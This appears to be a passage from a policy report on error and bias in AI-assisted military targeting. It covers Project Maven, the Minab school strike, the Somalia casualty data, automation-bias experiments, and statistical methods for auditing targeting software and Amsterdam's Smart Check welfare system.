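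### Three test cases

**Software that flags most men in one district.** Suppose the software flags 2,500 of the roughly 4,000 men in the market quarter. Even if it caught all 160 fighters there, 94 per cent of these flags would be wrong. The officers can't plead ignorance, because anyone who reads the list can see the pattern. In effect, the software applies the rule "man from the market quarter", whatever its features are called, and that rule resembles the signature Heller considered legally inadequate. Officers who use the list are treating sex and district as evidence of guilt. The flags could be right if most men in a place had joined a militia, but the army would need other evidence of that.

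**Software that flags police officers.** Police are generally civilians unless a state has made them part of its armed forces or they take a direct part in the fighting. But an army that regards them as members of the enemy group will count every flag as correct, as it would with the ministry clerk, and is then using police membership as a targeting criterion. If the army agrees that police are civilians, the argument about acceptance is unusually strong, since the army could often identify them from a staff list or a uniform. The ban on adverse distinction adds less here because it does not name occupation, but the principle of distinction still protects police officers.

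Software with equal error rates can still put one people in more danger if an army uses it only on them. Suppose an army is fighting two armed groups, each hidden among a different people of one million civilians, and its software wrongly flags 1 per cent of the civilians of either people. The army runs the software only on the first people, which produces 10,000 wrong flags, and has analysts investigate suspects from the second people by hand. A test of the software's error rates would not detect the unequal danger, which comes from the army's decision about where to use it.

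The army might have a good reason, such as having no informants among the first people. Without a good reason, it is giving civilians in similar situations very different protection because of the people they belong to. If the army has only one enemy, this comparison isn't possible, and the army would naturally search for fighters where they live. The law on discrimination then offers little help, but the army still has a duty to verify each of the 10,000.

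### When it becomes a crime

A state can violate the duty of precaution without anyone having committed a war crime. To convict someone of a war crime, a prosecutor has to prove what that person knew and intended, and the rules on this are contested. After an American attack destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, Human Rights Watch wrote to the US defence secretary that people who violate the laws of war recklessly are responsible for war crimes. A reckless person sees a serious risk and takes it anyway. The ICRC's study of customary law takes the same position, and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied it to attacks on civilians in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo.

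Cox (2021), a former US Army legal adviser, argues in *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes* that the tribunals' judgments support recklessness as a standard of guilt only in specific, limited conditions, and that the reasoning in Galić is badly flawed. He warns that a general recklessness rule would turn many accidents into war crimes. But under a narrow rule, officers who knowingly accept the errors in the market quarter might commit no crime, because they don't want any civilian to die.

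Even the wider rule would miss many people who use such software. In an article on the crime of attacking civilians, summarised in the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, Marta Bo finds that in most situations where people and machines work together, a prosecutor might be unable to prove even that the person foresaw and accepted the risk, because working with the machine changes what that person notices and understands. Antonio Coco likewise argues that courts judging operators must take into account automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much.

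Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want judges to close this gap by adapting existing doctrines. They would hold people responsible for knowingly relying on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely. They would also treat the software as a "digital subordinate" whose commanders, who could include developers and procurement officers, must answer for it. They reject strict liability, which would punish people regardless of what they knew.

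Under this proposal, the commander who read the error figures for the market quarter would be in a much worse position than the analyst who had 20 seconds to approve Idris as a target. But a rule that depends on knowledge gives an army a reason not to count its errors by group. The duty of precaution partly addresses this, because an army can violate it by negligently failing to find out its error rates for each group.

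## Maven and the human decision

An army that knows its software makes mistakes can still argue that the mistakes do little harm because a person checks each target before an attack. Officials often made this argument during the American war with Iran in 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to Newswav. He added that AI tools could finish in seconds work that used to take hours or days.

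Taken literally, Cooper's promise is about who gives the order. It addresses the fear that a machine will open fire on its own, but a person who gives the order can be wrong for the same reason as the software. To address concerns about error, officials need the stronger claim that the person will notice when the software is wrong and stop the attack. That requires a reviewer who has time to examine the case, sees evidence the software did not use, and can reject the strike.

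### What a reviewer can catch

The software in Idris's town flags 1,600 fighters and 980 civilians. Suppose an analyst reviews all 2,580 people and, to keep things simple, approves every fighter. Suppose also that he would wrongly approve one in ten civilians picked at random from the whole town.

That rate would leave 98 civilians on the list if the 980 were a random selection of civilians. But the software flagged them because their records look like a fighter's, and an analyst who reads the same records will tend to suspect the same people. He might approve nine in ten of them, which would leave 882 civilians on the list.

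| Review | Civilians left on the list | Share of the list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 980 | 38% |
| By an analyst whose mistakes are unrelated to the software's | 98 | 6% |
| By an analyst who reads the same records | 882 | 36% |

The two analysts in the table are equally good at judging a random civilian and differ only in whether their mistakes overlap with the software's. A second analyst with the same file would help very little. To remove Idris from the list, someone needs a different kind of evidence, such as a report from an informant who knows his shop or a video of customers queuing outside it.

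Such evidence takes time to find. Abraham's sources said they spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's junior targets, although Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the early reports of reviews lasting seconds are probably wrong. However long the reviews in Gaza took, an analyst with 20 seconds can do little more than read the score and the reasons for it.

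An analyst who discovers that Idris repairs phones must also be able to take him off the target list. Formal authority to do this helps little if superiors expect a certain number of targets a day, because somebody then has to replace every name the analyst removes.

### What Maven does

Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme for targeting, combines detectors with a platform for planning attacks. The detectors are computer vision models trained on drone video and other images. They mark objects such as vehicles and people so that analysts don't have to watch every minute of footage. Google worked on the programme at first but left in 2018 after protests over its role, and Palantir replaced it.

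Palantir's Maven Smart System puts information from many sources on one screen. In Iran it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It also identified which American unit was best placed to attack a target, and proposed routes and munitions. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes officers planning strikes by clicking and dragging, in minutes instead of the hours or days it once took.

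Reports differ on how far Maven chooses targets. The Decoder writes that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic and built into Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. Both accounts could be accurate if officers turned most of the points of interest into targets. Hudson writes that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, but "supported" could mean anything from finding a building to assigning an aircraft.

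Published figures on the detectors' accuracy are few and old. According to *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson, the first models detected fewer than 30 per cent of objects correctly in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times fewer than 10 per cent. In February 2024 Manson reported for Bloomberg that people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and under 30 per cent in snow. Those figures are nearly three years old, so today's detectors may do much better. The comparison also covers only tanks, and it doesn't include how often people or Maven mistook something else for a tank.

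The best-known evidence in Maven's favour concerns staffing. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the 18th Airborne Corps, with 20 people and the Maven Smart System, performed about as well as a targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000. The saving is large, but it leaves less time for review if the same 20 people have to check the targets. If each worked an eight-hour shift and they had 1,000 targets a day, they could spend less than ten minutes of one person's time on each target.

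### A vehicle in Barisha

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. While most of the surveillance was focused on the compound, Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Manson's book first revealed the software's role, and *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, reports this alongside a survivor's account.

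The survivor, a 35-year-old called Barakat, told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were driving home from a day's work at an olive press. Helicopters fired on them about 300 metres from the raid. The attack killed his friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, blew off his right arm and left him with limited use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

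This detection would count as a success in a test of Maven's accuracy, because there was a vehicle. If Barakat's account is right, the mistake was about who was in it, and a person made it. What the commander knew about the vehicle and how long he had to decide are not public. But his own observers had overlooked the vehicle, so he can't have had much independent evidence about it, and without the software the three men probably would not have been attacked.

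### Somalia before and after Maven

The same investigation, published on 18 November 2026 in partnership with The Intercept, tries to measure what happened to civilians across a whole campaign. By Manson's account, Maven reached an American base in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars compared the alleged US strikes it recorded in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the results. The last row of the table shows deaths per strike.

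| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mainly because the number of strikes more than doubled. At the earlier average toll per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly 9 in 64 to 32 in 153, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

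Maven could have contributed to the increase in strikes, since one of its aims was to find more targets faster, but the rules for strikes had also changed. American forces in Somalia had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The Intercept (2019) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of the country "areas of active hostilities", which lifted those rules. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

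The looser rules came nine months before Maven, so the earlier two-year period includes time under both strict and loose rules. Counting those nine months separately would help, because if strikes and deaths had already jumped by the summer of 2017, the rules would be the more likely cause. A firmer answer would need a list of the strikes that used Maven, which the Pentagon does not publish. The investigation acknowledges that this makes it nearly impossible to establish AI's role.

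The death counts are also disputed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts the number of civilians killed in the campaign since 2007 at between 91 and 167, while the US military accepts five. Airwars relies heavily on local Somali news and social media. If that coverage improved over the four years, part of the increase could come from better reporting.

The Intercept's headline, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is accurate but easy to misread as a claim that AI caused the rise. Shabibi concludes more narrowly that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support that conclusion, but they don't rule out that deaths would have risen even further without the software.

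### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that UN and Iranian officials put the death toll at 168 or more, including over 100 children younger than 12. Other counts are as high as about 175. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall was built between 2013 and 2016.

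Many people immediately suspected AI. Air Force Times reported that more than 120 House Democrats had asked the Pentagon whether the Maven Smart System identified the school as a target. According to *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, an early CNN report published by KSL, Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Officials told The New York Times that the cause was probably human error rather than new technology.

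Albergotti's sources gave a similar account. The base was probably on a target list that the military had compiled over decades, and human reviewers would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. A reviewer who noticed something odd would normally have requested a software comparison of old and new satellite images. Albergotti could not establish whether anyone did.

In July, three sources told CNN that alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly prompted users to re-verify the old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Senior commanders bypassed the alerts and approved the strikes. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, KEYT reported.

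By September, American media had reported that Pentagon investigators attributed the strike on an Iranian primary school to faulty intelligence, outdated images and too much reliance on AI, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the coverage. Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. Intelligence analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it.

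All of this comes from officials who spoke to reporters. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had not released its findings when lawmakers demanded them in July. By 20 September, the United States had still not publicly accepted responsibility.

On this evidence, the original mistake was that people had failed to update an old label on a building. Commanders then overrode the warnings that might have corrected it. None of these reports describes Maven classifying the school as a military site. Maven's part was that some staff took the absence of an alert from it as a sign that the intelligence was sound, although Palantir says that checking the intelligence was not Maven's job. The alerts that commanders bypassed may have been in a different program, which would explain why some staff were waiting for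 a warning that others had already dismissed.

People reviewed the target but apparently didn't look for independent evidence of the school, although such evidence existed and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. The commanders could have refused the target but chose speed. In *Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch called the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares the Minab strike with the American attacks on the Kunduz hospital in 2015 and on Zemari Ahmadi's family in Kabul in 2021, neither of which people blamed on AI.

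The error at Minab concerned a place, and there is no evidence that it was a demographic error. The school belonged to a network set up for children from families close to the Revolutionary Guard or other state institutions, according to an AP report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That helps to explain why it stood beside a base, but nothing published suggests that the families' identity influenced the decision to attack.

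### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias, or too much trust in a machine, can make people follow a wrong recommendation. It can also make them do nothing because the software has raised no alarm, as reportedly happened at Central Command. Experiments have mostly measured how often people follow wrong advice.

Kahn and colleagues ran an experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets sorted pictures of aircraft into friendly and enemy by the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds per picture. In most rounds, the researchers then gave them advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human analyst, and let them change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries, who had taken the same test in 2022.

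In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex, skill at the task and knowledge of AI.

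The cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice at almost the same rate, in 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of trials respectively. The researchers concluded that whatever made the cadets less gullible had not made them more willing to accept good advice.

These rejection figures are probably much too high. The researchers counted participants as rejecting advice if they did not switch, but people whose first answer was already right had no reason to switch. The analysis appears to include such people, because it covers 516 trials, and 236 cadets with five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44 per cent of rounds would produce about 519 in all. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

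Distrust of an automated system can be deadly. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues recount that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification.

The study offers encouraging evidence about training but little about reviewing a target list. The participants were students who volunteered for a little course credit, and the two groups took the test three years apart. More importantly, participants in the easier rounds could find the right answer by checking a guide, while an analyst who reads Idris's file has no such guide. The harder rounds, in which one feature of the aircraft was hidden, are closer to that situation, but the researchers left them out of this comparison because participants could not check the advice.

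The cadets also changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively trained and tested, compared with 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in training. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of good judgement, since a tested system normally deserves more trust. But in the experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Officers who hear that a system is 90 per cent accurate may likewise trust it in a district where it is usually wrong.

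In a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen 50 correct flags in a row has good reason to relax, and may then miss an error in the 51st.

### The case for better precision

Palantir now emphasises civilian protection in its sales pitch, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). A spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The argument is reasonable, because software can process more footage than any team of analysts, without fatigue, and can compare a building's appearance over many years.

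Albergotti applies this argument to Minab, where he thinks AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake because a closer comparison of satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. He compares military AI to self-driving cars, which he says have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers even though each accident gets more attention.

He is probably right that software could have spotted the changes, which were visible from space. But analysts had already spotted them in 2019, and the alerts had warned that the intelligence was old. Another detector would have given hurried commanders one more warning to ignore. A system that showed reviewers the 2019 note might have helped more, and the Maven Smart System is meant to bring scattered information together.

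The comparison with self-driving cars is weaker, because anyone can compare crashes per mile for cars with and without drivers, while the Pentagon publishes neither a list of the strikes that used Maven nor an error rate for them. Maven's supporters have mostly offered evidence about speed and staffing, and the one published comparison of accuracy, from 2024, found that people were more accurate.

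Jack Shanahan, the general who first directed Project Maven, told Albergotti there would be a risk of relying too much on the machine's output and cutting human review short. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval might not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Greater precision might not reduce civilian deaths, because faster targeting also allows more strikes. Suppose Maven had cut civilian deaths per strike in Somalia by a quarter. With 153 strikes instead of 64, deaths would still have risen from 25 to about 45. If supporters replied that more strikes may shorten a war, they would need evidence for that too.

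## What an audit before use could detect

People who review a target list shortly before an attack have little time to find the software's mistakes. An army has more time to find them in a pre-deployment audit, in which testers measure the system's errors, including its errors by demographic group. There is no such public audit for Lavender or SKYNET, so the audit methods and the evidence about them come mainly from medicine, lending and welfare.

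### Six tests

| Test | What it needs | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the training labels | The training files and lawyers to read them | Police, clerks or firefighters labelled as fighters | Fighters the army has never found |
| Count errors by group | Confirmed civilians, with their group | Civilians of one group flagged more often than others | Gaps in groups too small to measure |
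| Predict the group from features or scores | Group labels for a sample | Features that reveal ethnicity without naming it | Whether real differences explain the gap |
| Change one feature at a time | Permission to run the software | Features that push a score up or down | Features nobody thought to change |
| Repeat everything at each threshold | Scores as well as flags | Gaps that appear only at a lower cut-off | Thresholds outside the tested range |
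| Run the software silently beside analysts | Weeks of current data and staff to check results | Changes since training, and flags no better than the analysts' | What officers do once they see the scores |

The label review comes first because software trained on wrong labels learns them, however well everything else works. Lawyers and analysts who did not create the labels would read each file and ask whether the person met the legal test for being attacked. In Idris's town, where 20 of the 200 files the army has labeled as fighters describe firefighters, two people could do this in a week, before anyone trains the software. They would need records of how the labels were made. For health data, *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, recommends recording who chose the labels and how, with a warning wherever they depended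 on someone's discretion.

An auditor reading the files could not tell which fighters are missing from them, so the collection could be unrepresentative even if every label were correct. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* describes label bias as impossible to observe from such data alone, because a difference between groups may be real or may come from the labelling.

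Testers can look for proxies by training a second program to guess people's ethnicity from the features the first one uses. They can do this without knowing who is a fighter. But the second program can guess poorly even when the first one relies on a proxy. In the example of groups A and B, where the software wrongly flags civilians in A ten times as often as those in B, guessing a civilian's group from the phone-contact feature is right only 59 per cent of the time, little better than a coin toss. Yet 91 per cent of the civilians the software flags belong to A. Testers therefore need to examine people above the threshold separately.

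Changing one feature at a time shows what drives a score. Testers could replace the number of calls in Idris's file with the town average and see whether his score of 84 falls below 80. The method depends on choosing the right features. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested a version of it on artificial medical data in which they had planted the causes of bias. With the correct proxy features, their diagnostic classified all 144 test cases correctly. With the wrong ones, it recognised none of the 48 cases in which the model caused the bias, and its output contained no sign that it had failed. A similar failure could occur in Idris's town if testers changed his district but not the phone masts that reveal it.

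Repeating the tests at other thresholds takes little extra work, since the software has already computed the scores. These tests matter because officers may lower the threshold later, as B. said they did with Lavender. But if testers compare many groups at many thresholds, some gaps will look significant by chance, so they should decide beforehand which comparisons count. The army could also lock the software so that nobody can choose an untested threshold.

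In a silent run, the software scores people from current data, but nobody acts on the scores. Analysts choose targets as before without seeing them, and the testers later compare the analysts' choices with the scores. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the decisions it is supposed to improve. So if analysts investigate only their own suspects, nobody learns whether the other people the software flagged were fighters. The testers would have to have some of those people investigated too, along with some people chosen at random.

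### Finding out who is a civilian

NIST could count false matches in facial recognition because it knew whose face was in each photo. No army has an equally reliable list of who is a fighter. This lack of ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of the right answers, is the main obstacle to an audit.

Casualty records are a poor measure of a classifier's accuracy, because the attacker usually decides which of the dead were fighters. The Press Democrat's *Hidden Pentagon records reveal patterns of failure in deadly airstrikes*, a reprint of Azmat Khan's investigation for The New York Times, describes an American attack on the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar in July 2016. The military reported 85 fighters killed, but the attack killed more than 120 villagers in houses far from the front line. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, the investigation found similar bias in the planning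 of strikes and in the reviews of civilian casualties afterwards. If an audit treated such reviews as the truth, it would mark a classifier correct for making the same misjudgement.

The Israeli military's database of militants is compiled more carefully than a battlefield count. A source told +972 Magazine that the database links a specific piece of intelligence to each person it lists as certainly killed. But the same military collected and judged that intelligence, so comparing Lavender with the database would still partly measure the consistency of the military's own judgments.

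Records of living people have a different gap. An army usually investigates only people it already suspects, so it learns the truth about an unrepresentative few. Statisticians call this selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* illustrates it with bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases that person.

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026), a medical study, shows how misleading the resulting tests can be. The researchers trained three models to predict from recordings of the heart's electrical activity (ECGs) which patients would have a stent or bypass operation. They used only patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive heart examination, because the others had no confirmed diagnosis. They measured how often each model ranked a patient with the outcome above one without it,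 where 0.5 is no better than chance. The models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among the examined patients but 0.381 to 0.478 among the unexamined ones, where they tended to rank the wrong patients as being in danger.

Doctors send a patient with a normal-looking ECG for this examination only if something else worries them, such as the patient's symptoms. A normal ECG can therefore be associated with disease among examined patients, even though it is a good sign among patients in general. The comparison is imperfect because Schubert and colleagues had to judge the unexamined patients by a different outcome, serious heart trouble within 30 days. But models trained on kinds of heart attack that show up clearly on an ECG still scored 0.680 to 0.709, so the change of outcome probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

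The same thing could happen in Idris's town. Suppose the army investigates all 500 people who call many numbers and often change handsets, and finds that 100 (20 per cent) are fighters. It investigates people who rarely use a phone only if an informant has named them, and 30 of these 50 people (60 per cent) are fighters. Software trained on these 550 cases will treat a quiet phone as three times as suspicious as a busy one, although only 100 of the town's other 20,000 quiet phone users (0.5 per cent) are fighters. If testers hold back some of the 550 cases to check the software, as SKYNET's analysts held back couriers, those cases will show the same pattern and the software will pass.

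In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain why the usual corrections for unrepresentative samples often can't solve this problem, even when the data include everything the decision-makers knew. They propose filling some of the gaps with cases on which experts consistently agree. An army could, for example, count as civilians the kinds of people its analysts always clear. But analysts can agree because they share a prejudice.

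Another shortcut would be to test the software on people who are easy to confirm as civilians, such as teachers and nurses on a public payroll. This would probably make the software seem more accurate than it is, because it is most likely to mistake people who live like Idris for fighters, and no payroll lists them. A random sample of residents would include such people in the right proportion.

*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) points out that testers can compare the share of each group that a system flags even if they don't know which flags are right. The software in Idris's town flags 768 of the market quarter's 8,160 adults, or 9.4 per cent, and 2.0 per cent of adults elsewhere. This doesn't prove that the flags are wrong, because the quarter might have a higher share of fighters. But if even half of the flags were right,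 at least 384 fighters would have to live there, or 4.7 per cent of its adults. Officers who defend the list would have to defend that number too, and informants or captured membership records could contradict it.

### How many civilians an audit needs

Wrong flags are rare, so testers need many people to measure them. Suppose the software wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of civilians in one group and 0.2 per cent in another. With equal numbers from each group, the formula that Singh and colleagues give becomes

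*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*f*₁(1 − *f*₁) + *f*₂(1 − *f*₂)] / (*f*₂ − *f*₁)²

where *n* is the number of verified civilians in each group and *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the two false positive rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5 per cent, which means that testers would report a gap 5 per cent of the time if none existed. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80 per cent, which means that they would detect a real gap of this size four times out of five. With the numbers filled in,

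*n* ≈ 7.85 × (0.000999 + 0.001996) / 0.001² ≈ 23,500

The testers need about 23,500 civilians in each group, or 47,000 in all, because even that many would produce only about 24 wrong flags in one group and 47 in the other. Taking a larger share from the group with the higher rate would reduce the total by less than 3 per cent, even at the best split.

Larger gaps are much easier to find:

| Rate in one group | Rate in the other | Verified civilians needed in each |
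|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2,900 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 1,100 |
| 0.4% | 8% | 105 |

The last row shows the gap between the market quarter and the rest of Idris's town. The formula is only approximate for such small samples, but a few hundred verified civilians should be enough to detect that gap, so an army could not use the size of the audit as an excuse for skipping it.

The test in the first row needs 23,500 civilians, more than some groups contain. If testers checked every adult in a religious minority of 5,000, they would expect about five wrong flags at the lower rate and ten at the higher one, a difference that chance could easily produce. An occupational group can be even smaller. If a town has 60 reporters and the software wrongly flags 1 per cent of people who live as they do, ten times the usual rate, there is a 55 per cent chance that an audit of all 60 will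 find none wrongly flagged. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) makes the general point that a group can be so small that no statistical test gives a conclusive answer, however large the gap appears.

An audit that finds no gap is therefore ambiguous. Roy and colleagues list three possible explanations: there is no disparity, the testers looked at the wrong features, or the group was too small to reveal one. A useful report would state the smallest gap the testers could have detected in each group.

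At an hour per person, verifying 47,000 people would take 200 analysts almost six 40-hour weeks. Most of this work is unnecessary if fighters are rare. The testers could score 24,000 randomly chosen residents from each group and investigate only those the software flags. If 2 per cent of the residents are fighters, treating everyone else as a civilian changes the denominator of the false-positive rate by at most about 2 per cent. If the software catches 80 per cent of the fighters, it will flag about 840 people across both groups, and the 200 analysts could spend a full working day on each and finish within a week. This test would not show how many fighters the software had missed, but it would measure how often the software wrongly flags civilians.

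The method works only if the investigators are very accurate. Each group would contain about 384 flagged fighters and, at the lower rate, only 24 wrongly flagged civilians. If the investigators mistook 5 per cent of the fighters for civilians, they would add about 19 false errors to the 24 real ones. If they mistook wrongly flagged civilians for fighters because they read the same phone records as the software, they would leave those errors out of the count.

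### When nobody has recorded the group

Testers can't count errors by ethnicity if no file contains it. American lenders have the same problem, because the law generally bars them from collecting the ethnicity of people who apply for loans other than mortgages. Researchers and regulators often estimate it from surname and address:

P(group | surname, district) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(district | group)

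The first term on the right comes from national records of surnames and the second from a census. The US consumer finance regulator used this method in a case over car loans to minority borrowers, which Ally Bank settled for $98 million. The method assumes that, within a group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. That is doubtful where extended families live together, as in Gaza, where a file that Human Rights Watch found listed the largest families in each block.

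Turning such estimates into definite labels distorts the results. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, show that wrong guesses mix the groups together, which tends to shrink the measured gap between them. Suppose 10,000 civilians belong to a minority and 90,000 to the majority, and the software wrongly flags 8 per cent of the minority and 0.4 per cent of the majority. If the guesses are right for 90 per cent of the people in each group, the group labelled as minority will contain 9,000 minority civilians and 9,000 majority civilians. Its measured rate will be 4.2 per cent, against 0.5 per cent for everyone else, so the twentyfold gap will look less than ninefold. The guesses can also exaggerate a gap if their errors are related to the outcome. Xin and colleagues found distortions in both directions when they compared guessed with self-reported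 ethnicity in data on car insurance prices in North Carolina.

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, proved that such data generally can't determine the size of a gap. They can only give a range. Suppose the army in Idris's town knows how many civilians it wrongly flagged in each district (640 in the market quarter and 340 elsewhere) and the ethnic mix of each district, but not who belongs to which group. The possible error rates then depend on how segregated the town is:

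| | Minority is 90% of the quarter and 5% elsewhere | Minority is 98% of the quarter and 1% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible rate for the minority | 0% (others 1.1%) | 5.5% (others 0.6%) |
| Highest possible rate for the minority | 8.4% (others 0%) | 11.2% (others 0%) |

In the first town, the 800 civilians in the quarter who don't belong to the minority could account for all 640 wrong flags. That is far-fetched, but the data don't rule it out, so the audit can't establish even which group has the higher rate of wrong flags. In the second town, only 160 such people live in the quarter, so at least 480 of the wrong flags must fall on the minority. Its rate is at least nine times as high as everyone else's, whatever the missing labels would show. District figures can therefore provide strong evidence in a highly segregated town but almost none in a mixed one.

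### Smart Check: an audit that ended in abandonment

Amsterdam's welfare department ran many of these tests on a real system, and the city let outsiders examine the results. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), reported jointly by MIT Technology Review, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, describes the project. In 2019 the city began designing software called Smart Check to replace the caseworkers who decide which welfare applications need investigation. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes, and more than half the time they find nothing wrong.

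Smart Check computed a score from 15 features, including past benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They trained the software on 3,400 past investigations.

The training labels were weak. The city admitted that staff could interpret "investigation-worthy" subjectively, according to Lighthouse Reports. More than half of the training cases had that label, while caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice. The files covered only people whom someone had already chosen to investigate, so the selective labels problem applies here too.

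Lighthouse calculated four measures of error for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate (share of flags that were wrong) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive rate (share of blameless applicants flagged) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False positive share (wrong flags as a share of all applicants) | 13.7% | 17.7% |

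The false discovery rate was worse for Dutch applicants, and the other three measures were worse for everyone else. The figures imply that staff had labelled about 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants in this data and 60 per cent of the others as worth investigating. That difference could be real or come from the labelling, and the data aren't enough to tell which. The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly.

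The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants, so the test resembled a silent run. The model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Men were 14 per cent more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The city also checked its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

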